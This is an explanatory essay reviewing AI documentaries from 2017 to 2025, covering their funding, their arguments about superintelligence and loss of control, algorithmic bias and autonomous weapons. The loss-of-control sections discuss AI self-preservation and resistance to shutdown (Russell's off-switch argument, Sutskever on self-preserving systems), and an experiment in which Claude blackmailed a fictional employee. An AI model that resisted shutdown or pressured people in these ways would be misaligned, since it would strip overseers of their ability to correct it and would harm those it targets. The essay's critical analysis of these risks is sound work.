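# Documentaries about AI and AI risk, 2017 to 2025

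## The films and the ideas behind them

Between 2017 and 2025, filmmakers released many feature documentaries about artificial intelligence (AI) for general audiences. The films were shown in cinemas, on television, on Netflix and on YouTube. Some celebrate a scientific result, while others warn about biased software, weapons that pick their own targets, or machines that people can no longer control. Six of them cover most of the genre's subjects in those years. The table gives the year each film was first shown publicly.

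| Film | Director | Year | Length | Subject | Principal interviewees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AlphaGo* | Greg Kohs | 2017 | 90 min | The 2016 match at the board game Go between a computer program and Lee Sedol | Lee Sedol, Demis Hassabis, David Silver, Aja Huang, Fan Hui |
| *Do You Trust This Computer?* | Chris Paine | 2018 | 78 min | The benefits and, mostly, the dangers of AI | Elon Musk, Ray Kurzweil, Jerry Kaplan, Michal Kosinski, Jonathan Nolan |
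| *iHuman* | Tonje Hessen Schei | 2019 | 99 min | AI, surveillance and political power | Ilya Sutskever, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark, Kara Swisher |
| *Coded Bias* | Shalini Kantayya | 2020 | 90 min | Face recognition and other software that treats groups unequally | Joy Buolamwini, Cathy O'Neil, Meredith Broussard, Silkie Carlo |
| *Unknown: Killer Robots* | Jesse Sweet | 2023 | 68 min | Military uses of AI | Brandon Tseng, Stacie Pettyjohn, Sean Ekins, Emilia Javorsky |
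| *The Thinking Game* | Greg Kohs | 2024 | 83 min | Demis Hassabis, the AI lab DeepMind and its work on proteins | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, David Silver, Stuart Russell |

Several smaller films came out alongside them. Maxim Pozdorovkin's *The Truth About Killer Robots* (2018) examines deaths involving robots, including that of a worker at a Volkswagen factory in Germany. *Machine* (2019) covers subjects from driverless cars to pilotless bombers. The New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, in its review *Machine* (2020), saw the film partly as an attempt to reassure people who think of the Terminator. In *We Need to Talk About A.I.* (2020), Leanne Pooley asks scientists and the film director James Cameron whether machines will surpass people. Adam Bhala Lough could not get an interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, so he commissioned an AI imitation of Altman and talked to it for *Deepfaking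 Sam Altman* (2025).

### Five terms

Machine learning is a way of making software in which the program works out its own rules from examples or practice, so a programmer doesn't have to write them all. An email spam filter, for example, learns to recognize junk mail from thousands of messages that users have already thrown out. The V&A museum's page *Interview with DeepMind* describes machine learning as trial and error, and gives the example of a program that played many 1980s Atari videogames better than a person after a few hours' practice. That description fits game-playing programs, but face-recognition software mostly learns from labelled photographs. If the photographs show few dark-skinned women, the software will tend to do badly on their faces.

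Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system able to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people. The Go program in *AlphaGo* beat one of the best players in the world but could not have played noughts and crosses. An AGI could do a shop's accounts and also learn a new card game from the rulebook. Writers on the films use the term loosely. The synopsis in The Film Collaborative's *The Thinking Game* describes AI that "matches or surpasses human abilities on a wide range of tasks", which conflates AGI with something much stronger. The interviewer in Ain't It Cool News' *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday* describes AGI as "a true thinking creation", which raises the separate question of whether a machine has a mind, while the definition concerns only what the system can do.

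Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at almost every intellectual task. A chess app on an ordinary phone already plays better than the world champion, and a superintelligence would have a similar lead in law, engineering, persuasion and nearly everything else. Nobody had built one when these films came out, so directors could film people talking about superintelligence but could not film an actual system.

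Algorithmic bias means software errors or decisions that harm some groups more than others. For example, an automatic passport gate might open at once for most travellers but repeatedly send people with darker skin to the staffed desk. Joy Buolamwini, the researcher at the centre of *Coded Bias*, encountered the problem at the MIT Media Lab, where face-detection software detected her face only when she put on a white mask.

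An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone whose pilot decides remotely when to fire does not meet this definition, and neither does the drone that opens *Unknown: Killer Robots*. According to Ready Steady Cut's *Unknown* (2023), that drone uses self-driving technology to map buildings and send back live pictures, sparing a person the risk, and "a very brief explainer" on autonomous weapons comes only afterward. The reviewer thought this was a clever way to ease the audience in. But it may also lead viewers to think that choosing whom to kill is only a small step beyond flying without a pilot, when the two are different abilities.

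### Three ways of making a case

Greg Kohs filmed a five-game Go match in Seoul in March 2016 between Lee Sedol, a South Korean champion, and AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, the London lab that Google had bought two years earlier. AlphaGo won four of the games. Go has around 10<sup>170</sup> possible board positions, and Kohs told Jackson Wild, a nature and science film organisation, that experts had thought a program able to compete with a top professional was at least a decade off. Kohs had started out at NFL Films, which makes films about American football, and that background influenced the film. The Los Angeles Times, in *Ancient Chinese board game treated with NFL-like drama and intrigue* (2017), called it "choreographed", with the same drama on and off the field as his work at NFL Films.

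Filming this way can capture people who do not yet know how things will end. Sloan Science & Film's *AlphaGo versus Lee Sedol* singles out a control room scene in which the computer scientists huddle together and read out the program's predictions, a moment no later interview could recover. But a board game match is poor evidence about anything beyond the match. Hollander wrote in *AlphaGo* (2017), the programme note for the Tribeca festival, that the film reveals as much about the human mind as about the future of AI. The claim about the mind is fair, since Lee's face is on screen for much of the film, but the footage shows little about the future of AI except that one program got very good at one game. Kohs fills the gap with opinion. *VIFF 2017* (2017), a review in the Vancouver newspaper the Georgia Straight, called the film "genuinely gripping" but complained that Kohs quotes the chess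 champion Garry Kasparov on how well a good human and a machine work together "without considering who built the machine". A plainer objection is that the human and the machine were opponents in Seoul, so nothing in the match bears on Kasparov's point.

*The Thinking Game* extends the method over years and adds a biography of Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and a former chess prodigy. It centers on AlphaFold, a program that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks, a problem that had occupied biologists for fifty years. Kohs told Ain't It Cool News that the crew followed many research threads at DeepMind, and that within the first year of filming they pinned up a card with a doodle of a medal, code-named "ABBA", for the Nobel Prize they didn't dare mention. Hassabis and a colleague, John Jumper, won it in 2024. The story is charming, but a crew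 that films several teams and then builds its documentary around the one that succeeded will make research look more likely to succeed than it is, even if it shows that team's real setbacks.

*Coded Bias* follows Buolamwini's inquiry from her discovery in the lab to her testimony before the US Congress. Its director, Kantayya, had read Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* and watched Buolamwini's TED talk. The great strength of this form is that it can demonstrate a problem. Kantayya described standing beside Buolamwini at a computer that detected Kantayya's face but not Buolamwini's, which anyone can grasp without knowing how the software works. This proves that the failure happens, but measuring how often it happens, and to whom, requires a test on many faces, which Buolamwini carried out in a study called *Gender Shades*. For the wider claims, about software that decides who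 gets hired or who gets health care, the audience has to rely on the researchers Kantayya interviews. They are well qualified (Kantayya counted seven with doctorates, besides the data journalist Meredith Broussard), but a film that follows Buolamwini as she learns has no natural place for somebody to cross-examine her.

Viewers need to take particular care with two of Kantayya's choices. The Sloan Film Summit's *CASE STUDY* (2022), an account of how Kantayya made and sold the film, records that she used graphic effects to give the audience "the point of view and the voice of the AI", so these sequences are illustrations and don't prove anything. In the part shot in China, the woman on screen praises face recognition for its convenience. Kantayya believed it would have been dangerous for anyone there to criticise the system, so the woman's praise is weak evidence of what people in China think.

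Paine and Hessen Schei build their films mainly from interviews with experts. Such interviews are useful records of what people believe, but they don't establish whether those beliefs are right. When Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, talks about AGI in *iHuman*, the audience learns what a leading builder of the technology expected of it in 2019. Footage of Musk warning about superintelligence likewise shows only what Musk thinks. The editing hides this limit by joining answers from separate rooms, to questions nobody hears, into what sounds like a conversation with a conclusion. It also makes the speakers seem equally authoritative. In *Do You Trust This Computer?* Jonathan Nolan, who writes science fiction for film and television, appears among people who build or study AI. Hessen Schei also represents AI as an abstract animated figure that develops as *iHuman* goes on, and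 an audience may well remember the figure better than the arguments.

Interview films also depend on who agrees to be interviewed. Lough's imitation Altman makes a joke of this difficulty. Filmmakers still faced it in 2026, when Hassabis appeared in *The AI Doc* but Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta declined, according to the Sundance Institute's *"The AI Doc" Asks the Question No One Wants to Answer*. But interview films are cheap to make. Documentary magazine describes another 2026 film, *Ghost in the Machine*, as self-funded and assembled from nearly forty Zoom interviews and archive clips. A critic of the AI companies can make a film like that without asking them for access.

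### Money, access and ownership

The idea of filming the Go match came from DeepMind. Gary Krieg, who produced both of Kohs's films, told Ain't It Cool News that Hassabis asked whether Google Creative Lab, a design and marketing team inside Google where Krieg then worked, could send a camera crew to the tournament. Kohs had done jobs for the team, which made him "a trusted filmmaker". The filmmakers were therefore chosen by staff at DeepMind's parent company. Krieg and Kohs went to London before the match to film the final weeks of preparation, and by the second day in Seoul they had decided they had a feature film. It is less clear who paid for it. The Tribeca credits that accompany Hollander's note list individual producers and a sales agent but no financier, and Krieg's account does not cover the funding. Netflix distributed the film, which is now free on YouTube.

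The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), which draws on an article by Ben Cohen in *The Wall Street Journal*, states that Google funded *The Thinking Game* and kept the copyright. DeepMind gave Kohs free access to its London headquarters, including areas closed to some of its own staff. The one condition Kohs named was that the crew must not tell one research team what another was doing. Krieg said that Hassabis urged the filmmakers early on to concentrate on "why we're doing it, not how we're doing it", advice they liked as storytellers. Even so, a subject of the film was proposing what it should be about, and he chose a question that a company with a mission is already prepared to answer.

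*The Thinking Game* premiered at Tribeca in June 2024, reached paid streaming in February 2025 and had a short run in British cinemas in March. Google then released it free on DeepMind's YouTube channel on 25 November 2025 to mark AlphaFold's fifth anniversary. Google owned the lab, paid for the film, held the rights and ran the channel. The Express Tribune's writer grants that the film is flattering but thinks that critics who call it advertising "miss the point", since Kohs shows a process the public never sees. The film does show that process, and no one has shown that Google dictated the cut. The bigger problem is who gets to speak. RMDB's catalogue entry for the film names eighteen people. At least seven of them worked at DeepMind, two are Hassabis's parents, and Eric Schmidt used to run Google. The entry also lists Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has long warned about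 the risks of advanced AI, but people with ties to Google or Hassabis heavily outnumber him.

The other films have entanglements too, most of them milder. Papercut Films produced *Do You Trust This Computer?*, and Musk, one of its star interviewees, later paid for a weekend of free streaming. *iHuman* came from two Nordic companies, Up North Film and Made in Copenhagen, and opened at the Amsterdam documentary festival in November 2019. Common Sense Media, a guide for parents, names Netflix as the studio behind *Unknown: Killer Robots*, which Netflix also released as part of a July 2023 series of four films. Heaven of Horror's *Unknown* (2023) lists the others, including films on a lost pyramid and a "cosmic time machine". Some of the access for *Killer Robots* came from the industry, since one of its main interviewees, Brandon Tseng, co-founded the military drone company Shield AI.

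*Coded Bias* is the clearest contrast with Kohs's films. The Sloan Film Summit lists its budget as undisclosed and its only source of finance as 7th Empire Media, Kantayya's own company. She wrote, directed and produced the film, shooting on and off in the United States, Britain and China as people became available. Buolamwini and other researchers and campaigners gave her access, and none of them sold the software in question. Distributors became involved later. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation's Science on Screen programme took the film to more than eighty virtual cinemas during the pandemic, Women Make Movies handled schools and universities, the public broadcaster PBS showed it on television, and Netflix bought the streaming rights and launched it worldwide in April 2021. Netflix itself uses algorithms to recommend titles to subscribers, but the film was already finished when it became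 involved.

This independence limited Kantayya's access. No maker of face-recognition software let her spend years inside its offices, so *Coded Bias* shows the software failing but not the meetings in which engineers chose the training photographs or managers decided that the product was ready to sell. Kohs was present for decisions of that kind at DeepMind, as a guest of the people making them.

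## Superintelligence: the promise and the danger

*AlphaGo* opens with talk of Go in almost religious terms. Coconote's *Exploring Go, AI, and AlphaGo's Impact*, a transcript of the film, begins with a comparison of serious play to "putting your hand on the third rail of the universe", followed a little later by the idea that people play because they want to understand what understanding is. Hassabis wrote more soberly on Google Arts & Culture, where he called Go a game of intuition and said DeepMind's ambition was to "solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else". Both of Kohs's films rest on that promise. If Go takes intuition and a machine wins at it, the machine seems to have gained something much broader than skill at a board game.

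AlphaGo's intuition is less mysterious in light of how it learned. As the philosopher Carissa Véliz explains in Practical Ethics' *A Sad Victory* (2019), the program trained on 100,000 games by strong amateurs and then played against itself millions of times. It learned from the amateur games which moves a person would probably make, and from self-play which moves tend to win. The two differed at move 37 of game two, when AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge. Professionals seldom play there so early because it concedes territory along the side. The program put the chance of a human making the move at about one in ten thousand, but its calculations favoured it. Michael Redmond, a top professional commentating in English, called the move creative, and Lee took unusually long to reply.

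Lee lost the first three games and won the fourth, to cheers. Fans still treat that win as a symbol of humans over machines. According to Blue Roof Politics' *Lee Se-dol, Go Champion, Looks Back on Defeating AI*, which reports on his memoir, however, he won with a move he would not have tried against a person, meant to make the program miscalculate. He felt he had cheated, so he played game five without such tricks and lost. His account shows that a program that had just beaten one of the best players alive three times in a row still had a weakness he could exploit. Lee had also underestimated the program, and admits in *8 years later* that he had expected an easy victory.

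Sloan Science & Film wrote that Kohs seemed to accept that machines will help people become better people, and pointed to Lee's remark that the match had given him a new reason to play. Lee retired three years after the match. Véliz noticed how sad nearly everyone in the film looked, including the winners. One member of the DeepMind team could not celebrate, and Hassabis admitted feeling "ambivalent". She concluded that technology is valuable only if it improves people's lives, and that AlphaGo had not yet been shown to do so.

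### From proteins to general intelligence

*The Thinking Game* works well as a reply to Véliz, because knowing a protein's shape helps biologists understand diseases and design drugs. The Wire's *The People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are Doing*, a review of Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, recounts that Hassabis declared protein folding within reach on a Seoul street at midnight, just after the Go match was won. In 2020 AlphaFold succeeded at CASP, a contest in which teams predict protein structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. Kohs presents this as a step toward AGI. In the film, Hassabis says his life's goal is to solve AGI and to use AI on scientific problems along the way, and Stuart Russell says AGI's arrival will divide human history in two.

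The film's weak point is its move from protein folding to AGI. DeepMind's engineers designed AlphaGo and AlphaFold for one task each, and both times they had many examples to train on and a clear way to score the result. These two successes are good evidence that learning from data works on more problems than people had expected, and that DeepMind is good at choosing them. They are much weaker evidence that a single system could do both jobs and then take on a third that nobody had prepared it for. Leslie Felperin, reviewing the film for the Guardian in March 2025, found it competent and an approachable introduction to the subject, but thought it had at times the flavour of a "corporate video". That criticism fits this part of the film in particular, because it presents the company's achievements in place of an argument.

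By late 2026 there was better evidence for the promise than anything Kohs had filmed. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) described OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about which computing tasks are hard to solve even approximately. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. In December DeepMind itself posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) that a team of AI agents using a version of Gemini 4 had done the work, guided by a mathematician. Gemini is a general-purpose model that also writes software and answers everyday questions, so this success, unlike AlphaGo's, is evidence of general ability. But in mathematics, as in Go, a computer can check whether an answer is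 right, which is not true of most human work.

### How people might lose control

Paine and Hessen Schei share Kohs's expectation that machines will become vastly more capable, and they draw a darker conclusion from it. Loss of control means a situation in which people can no longer correct or switch off an AI system. The argument for fearing it has three premises:

1. Machines will surpass people at almost every intellectual task.
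2. Their aims may differ from ours.
3. If their aims do differ, we may be unable to correct them.

Different speakers in *Do You Trust This Computer?* present parts of the argument, and they disagree about how much follows from it. In the film's dialogue list (The Film Collaborative, 2018), the physicist Max Tegmark asks only that people be open to the possibility of losing control. Musk goes further and says that an AI with a goal *will* destroy humanity if humanity happens to be in the way. Two of the argument's claims are only about what may happen, so it can support Tegmark's conclusion but not Musk's.

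Paine relies heavily on games to support the claim that machines will surpass us. The blogger Tim Urban describes AI's victories at Go and poker and concludes that once AI gets a skill "it is unstoppable". He is treating separate programs as one. AlphaGo came from DeepMind and the poker player from Carnegie Mellon University, and neither could play the other's game. At least one professional critic was misled, since Flick Filosopher's *Do You Trust This Computer? documentary review* credits DeepMind's AI with being the world's best poker player as well. Musk's claim that DeepMind's system "can win at any game" was also false, since DeepMind did not have a program that beat the human benchmark on all 57 standard Atari games until 2020.

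Russell makes a better argument, using the history of nuclear physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from atoms. Leo Szilard, a younger physicist, read this the next morning, was annoyed, and within months had figured out how a nuclear chain reaction could work. Russell infers that three or four breakthroughs of that size might be enough for superintelligence. The story shows that experts can be badly wrong about what is impossible, but it can't show that the breakthroughs are coming, because other technologies, such as practical fusion power, have stayed a few decades away for most of a century.

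The strongest objection to the first premise comes from Sutskever, who features prominently in *iHuman*. Years after that film, he said in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they are worse than we are at applying what they have learned to new situations. If that remained true, a machine could excel at many tasks it was trained on and still fall short of general intelligence. The proofs of 2026 weaken the objection without removing it, and on balance the first premise is much easier to believe now than when Paine's film came out.

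The second premise does not require an evil machine. Russell imagines giving an AI the objective of curing cancer, then discovering that its methods conflict with other things people care about. Musk compares humanity to an anthill in the path of a road whose builders have nothing against ants. Sutskever makes the same point with animals. People are fond of them but don't ask their permission "when the time comes to build a highway". He thinks truly autonomous AGIs would treat humans the same way by default. He also thinks something like natural selection would favour systems that put their own survival first, unless their makers give them the right aims.

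Vice's *‘Do You Trust This Computer’ Is a Documentary That Taught Me Nothing* objects that AI cannot yet set its own goals, and that its creators, most of whom want profit, set them instead. This is a good point about responsibility, but it doesn't answer Russell's concern about an AI that pursues exactly the goal people gave it. AlphaGo is a harmless example. DeepMind built it to maximise its chance of winning, so it would choose a move with a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80% chance of winning by twenty, and commentators mistook some of its moves for blunders. Paine's film gives a harmful example, Facebook's news feed. Michal Kosinski, a psychologist who studies what online data reveals about people, explains that the software's task was to keep users engaged, and that false stories spread even though Facebook's own engineers disliked them.

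The comparison with roads has a different flaw. People design AI systems, train them, and test them before use, whereas ants did none of this with the road builders. Developers can therefore look for indifference to human interests and try to prevent it. The real disagreement is over whether they can do so reliably, which the analogy can't resolve.

The film is weakest on the third premise, that we may be unable to correct a system whose aims are wrong. The obvious objection is that people can turn a computer off. Sean Gourley, who runs the AI company Primer, replies that nobody could unplug a system spread across the planet and "across the solar system", which assumes that people have already let it spread that far. The real failures in the film are evidence against the premise. Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within about a day, after internet users had taught it to post racist messages.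 In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs reacting to one another wiped a trillion dollars off share prices in minutes, but the market recovered most of the loss the same afternoon. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft compares today's AI with the Wright brothers' first flight and expects machines beyond human control in about sixty-five years. But his account of aviation includes control towers, which people built to keep planes safe.

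Russell gave a stronger reason in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). A system cannot achieve its goal once somebody has switched it off, so a capable enough system has a reason to prevent that, whatever the goal is. Tay is therefore a poor guide to the future, since it repeated insults but had no plan for staying online. The third premise depends heavily on the other two, because the system has to be capable enough to foresee being switched off and outwit the people trying to do it, and it has to have a goal they don't share.

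### Who is the dictator?

Musk's most quoted lines in the film conflate two dangers, rule by the people who own a superintelligence and rule by the machine itself. He first says that a company or small group that developed godlike superintelligence could take over the world. He then says that an evil human dictator at least dies, whereas an AI would live forever as "an immortal dictator from which we could never escape". *Elon Musk Is Railing Against AI Again* (Ducharme, 2018), a report for Fortune, attributed the immortality to the developers instead.

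The danger of a ruler using AI to hold on to power assumes that the AI obeys, while the danger of an AI ruling assumes that it doesn't. Solving the problem of control would therefore remove the second danger but could make the first worse. Sutskever is talking about obedient AI when he warns of "infinitely stable dictatorships", and *iHuman*, which covers surveillance and policing, is mostly about the same kind. Musk's remedy of "democratized" AI, spread among many people, would make it harder for one group to seize power. But it would do little about a system that nobody can correct, and having more developers might make it more likely that someone builds one.

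Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, connected the two dangers more carefully in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of a few top AIs, about ten minds will decide almost everything. Nobody can currently choose the values of those minds, because nobody knows how to instil values reliably. In his scenario, a company's leaders might wrongly believe that they were the rulers.

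Musk's other remedy is for people to "merge with AI or be left behind". He had co-founded Neuralink, which develops brain implants, so he had a commercial interest in that advice. Vice's main complaint is that Paine never pushes people like this to account for their own work. Paine shows Rana el Kaliouby, the head of Affectiva, teaching six-year-olds about software that reads facial expressions, but leaves out that companies use it to sell more. Gourley predicts that machines will take millions of jobs, and nobody asks him about his company Primer, whose early customers included Walmart and the CIA's investment arm. Vice points out that the people who call the danger inevitable are the ones best placed to do something about it. This is the most damaging criticism of the film, because the third premise is about what people will be able to do, and Paine interviewed some of the relevant people.

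Other critics mostly complained that the film was thin. Vice called it "a montage of soundbites", and Los Angeles Times' *‘Do You Trust This Computer?’ lays out a scary case* found it "breezy to a fault", with articulate speakers who only have time for the basics. Rotten Tomatoes' *Do You Trust This Computer?* counts 69% of thirteen reviews as favourable, and among them the Hollywood Reporter thought it more thoughtful than some earlier films on the subject. Flick Filosopher also noticed that Paine had left out Eric Schmidt of Google, who thought Musk was wrong. Mark Zuckerberg also disagreed with Musk, and NewsMobile (2018) recalled his public attack on Musk's predictions the year before. *iHuman* included a wider range of views. Reviewing the film in *iHuman*, Taylor (2020) praised Hessen Schei for including both the optimism of Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of machine learning, and the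 worries of human rights lawyers, though she took from the film that AI will one day be in charge and that this seems unavoidable.

### "We have five years"

Tegmark says in Paine's film that if it takes twenty years to work out how to keep AI beneficial, people should start today. Paine then cuts to Musk, who says, "We have five years." Musk adds that he is completely sure digital superintelligence will arrive in his lifetime, but he does not explain what will happen in five years. Flick Filosopher took him to mean the time left before computers exceed us and escape our control. The forum post *Disturbing must-see Documentary on our Ongoing AI Revolution* also understood him to mean that superintelligence could be five years away.

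On that reading Musk was wrong. The most prominent AI system of 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4, wrote fluently and did well in exams but was far from outperforming the best people at almost everything. Researchers at Microsoft called it an early and still incomplete AGI, and even that was generous. Paine's editing also allows a milder reading, in which five years was the time left for Tegmark's safety work. That reading has held up better. In 2023 more than 1,300 technology leaders and researchers asked for a pause in AI development to consider the risks, and the safety work was plainly unfinished. But a warning that fits both readings is hard to prove wrong, and Paine could have asked Musk which he meant. David Ferrucci, who led the development of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson, was more precise. He predicted in the same film that within three to five years a computer would learn by itself how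 to understand, much as a human mind does. People still argue over whether GPT-4 did that, but the claim itself is clear.

Musk has kept making forecasts. *Elon Musk on AGI Safety, Superintelligence, and Neuralink* (2024), a summary of an interview from March of that year, reports that he gave even odds of AI better than any individual human by the end of 2025, and expected AI to exceed all humans combined by 2029 or 2030. He put the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 20%, far from the certainty of his anthill comparison. No such system had appeared by the end of 2025, though he had given it only even odds. In July 2026, in The Economist's *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), he thought that humans would no longer be in control in ten years. According to Cockatoo's transcript of the interview, he said that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence in around five years", which is 2031. That is a year or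 two later than his 2024 forecast, which had also been about five years ahead.

Other forecasters later adopted timelines as short as Musk's. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65% chance in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Another group, Sentinel, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (November 2026). Five years to superintelligence was an extreme forecast in 2018 but a fairly cautious one by the end of 2026. One bad date from Musk is therefore a poor reason to dismiss the argument, though the newer forecasts don't make his 2018 one right, since a person who predicts something within five years every year will eventually be correct.

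### The dispute restaged in *The AI Doc*

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, reached American cinemas in March 2026 and covers both the promise and the danger. Roher, who is about to become a father, talks first to people who expect catastrophe, then to people who expect abundance, then to those who want a path between the two, and finally to the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

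Emily Bender, a linguist and well-known critic of AI companies, gave Roher an interview and disliked how he used it. Muldowney and Bender (2026), in *A tale of two "AI" documentaries*, call the film a vehicle for hype "of the doomer-booster variety". In their view, the people who promise paradise and the people who predict extinction are promoting the same imaginary machine. The criticism applies equally to the earlier films, because Kohs's promise and Paine's danger both assume that machines will surpass us. Calling such a machine imaginary was easier in January 2026 than it would have been after that autumn's proofs. Their complaint about fact-checking stands regardless. Roher lets one speaker claim that AI makes images "from scratch", although such systems depend on enormous collections of existing pictures, and another claim that AI can uncover the patterns of the entire universe.

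The communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt attacks the film on different grounds in Techdirt's *The AI Doc’s Falsehoods And False Balance*. She thinks Roher gives the prophets of doom undeserved credibility by presenting them alongside scientists such as Fei-Fei Li, and hides their more extreme views, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky's willingness to see governments destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Her best example is an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude blackmailed a fictional employee. Jeffrey Ladish, a safety researcher, tells Roher that the model learned to do this on its own. Weiss-Blatt replies that Anthropic's researchers went through hundreds of prompts to produce that result. Viewers needed to know this, because it means the experiment doesn't measure how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. It is still some evidence for the second premise, since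 a model can choose a harmful means under pressure without being told to.

Weiss-Blatt is less convincing on regulation. Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company, says in the film that selling a sandwich is more regulated than developing AI, and she answers that consumer, privacy and discrimination laws already cover AI. Those laws do apply, but they mostly govern what a company does with a product, and Leahy was talking about building one. TheWrap's *‘The AI Doc’ Review* (2026) also criticizes the film for false balance, but for the opposite bias. Its critic thinks Roher gives equal credence to chief executives who stand to make fortunes from AI and hardly mentions their conflict of interest. Paine made much the same mistake eight years earlier.

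Roher has not really rebutted any of this. "I'm really scared," he says in Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026), an interview from October, and he describes struggling to keep what he learned separate from the rest of his life. His fear is sincere, and it fits Weiss-Blatt's view that he absorbed the panic when he should have investigated it. Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and whose appeal for action closes the film, has more of an answer. On the podcast Making Sense, he argued that AI's harms could destroy the world that would have enjoyed its benefits, and that the benefits do not prevent those harms. If he is right, a film that gives the two sides equal time does mislead, but by understating the danger. However, his argument works only for harms on that scale, so it assumes what Weiss-Blatt disputes.

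Harris told Democracy Now! that companies and countries are in an arms race, and that this will change once "the fear of all of us losing" outweighs each side's fear of losing to the other. Events since 2023 give some reason to doubt that prediction. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who all appear in *The AI Doc*, signed a public statement in May 2023 that AI poses a risk of human extinction, and their companies then built much more powerful models.

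## Biased algorithms and autonomous weapons

Shalini Kantayya and Jesse Sweet warn about software that people were already using or testing when they filmed it, so their arguments don't depend on anyone building a superintelligence. Kantayya makes the simpler argument in *Coded Bias*. Software already helps decide who gets a job, whom the police investigate and who gets medical treatment, and it can fail some groups more often than others. No American law required anyone to test for such failures before using the software, so she argues that lawmakers should pass one.

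In *Coded Bias* (2020), a Stanford HAI interview, Kantayya said that algorithms nobody had properly vetted were "already deciding" who gets hired and how long a prison sentence lasts. "Deciding" is too strong for the courts, where a judge may see a risk score but still passes the sentence. Employers could not legally discriminate in hiring, with or without software, but a rejected applicant has to suspect the software before suing and usually can't see how it treated other applicants. That is a good reason to test the software in advance, and Cathy O'Neil proposes something similar in the film, an equivalent of the FDA, the US agency that approves medicines.

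Some of the film's supporting material is less reliable. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci describes an experiment in which Facebook showed millions of users different reminders to vote, and a version with pictures of friends who had voted brought out about 300,000 more people. She concludes that Facebook can swing an election "with a very light touch". The experiment measured turnout, though, and to swing an election Facebook would also have to show the reminder mainly to one side's supporters. Kantayya told Stanford HAI that China gives people a social credit score that can be affected by their friends' scores. China had blacklists, many of them for people who ignored court judgments, and a mix of local pilot programs, but no single national score of that kind.

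### From the white mask to *Gender Shades*

The white mask showed that the software had failed at detection, the step of finding a face in a picture. Joy Buolamwini next tested a different step, in which software labels a face male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) audited three commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. Timnit Gebru was working at Microsoft Research at the time.

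In one US government set of test photographs, 79.6% of the people had lighter skin and only 4.4% were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, countries whose parliaments had many women. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, and the researchers called the first three types lighter and the other three darker. They ran the portraits through the products in April and May 2017. The table gives the percentage of faces that each product labelled with the wrong sex.

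| Company | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 6.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 | 10.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 | 12.1 |

A company that published only the last column would have hidden most of the problem. Suppose a test set has 90 faces of lighter-skinned men and ten of darker-skinned women, and the software gets all the men right and three of the women wrong. Its overall accuracy is 97%, but it fails on 30% of the women. With 50 faces from each group and the same error rates, the software would make 15 mistakes and score 85%.

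Worse photographs from the African parliaments probably don't explain the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru checked this with the South African portraits, which were sharp, consistently lit and included both lighter and darker faces. Microsoft's product made no mistakes there on men or lighter-skinned women, but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women. This doesn't establish that skin colour itself caused the errors. The researchers suggested that face shape, or how people present themselves as men or women, might also differ from what the software had learned. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, Microsoft quickly and dramatically improved its results for Black women by balancing its training data.

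### Identifying a person

Police use facial recognition to identify suspects and rarely need it to tell them whether someone is a man or a woman. The software scores how alike two faces are, and whoever runs it chooses a cutoff above which the score counts as a match. A passport gate makes one such comparison, but a police search may compare one photograph with millions, so there are far more chances for a stranger to score above the cutoff. *Gender Shades* tested how well software classified gender, not how well it matched faces. Software that misclassifies a woman as a man might still recognise her correctly, so IBM's 34.7% error rate is not a rate of mistaken identity.

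The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the main official tests of facial identification software. The best software is now very accurate when the photographs are good. The Federation of American Scientists describes a test from early 2025 in which the leading system searched 1.6 million police mugshots. It missed a correct match about once in 2,000 searches, and wrongly matched somebody who wasn't in the collection about once in 300.

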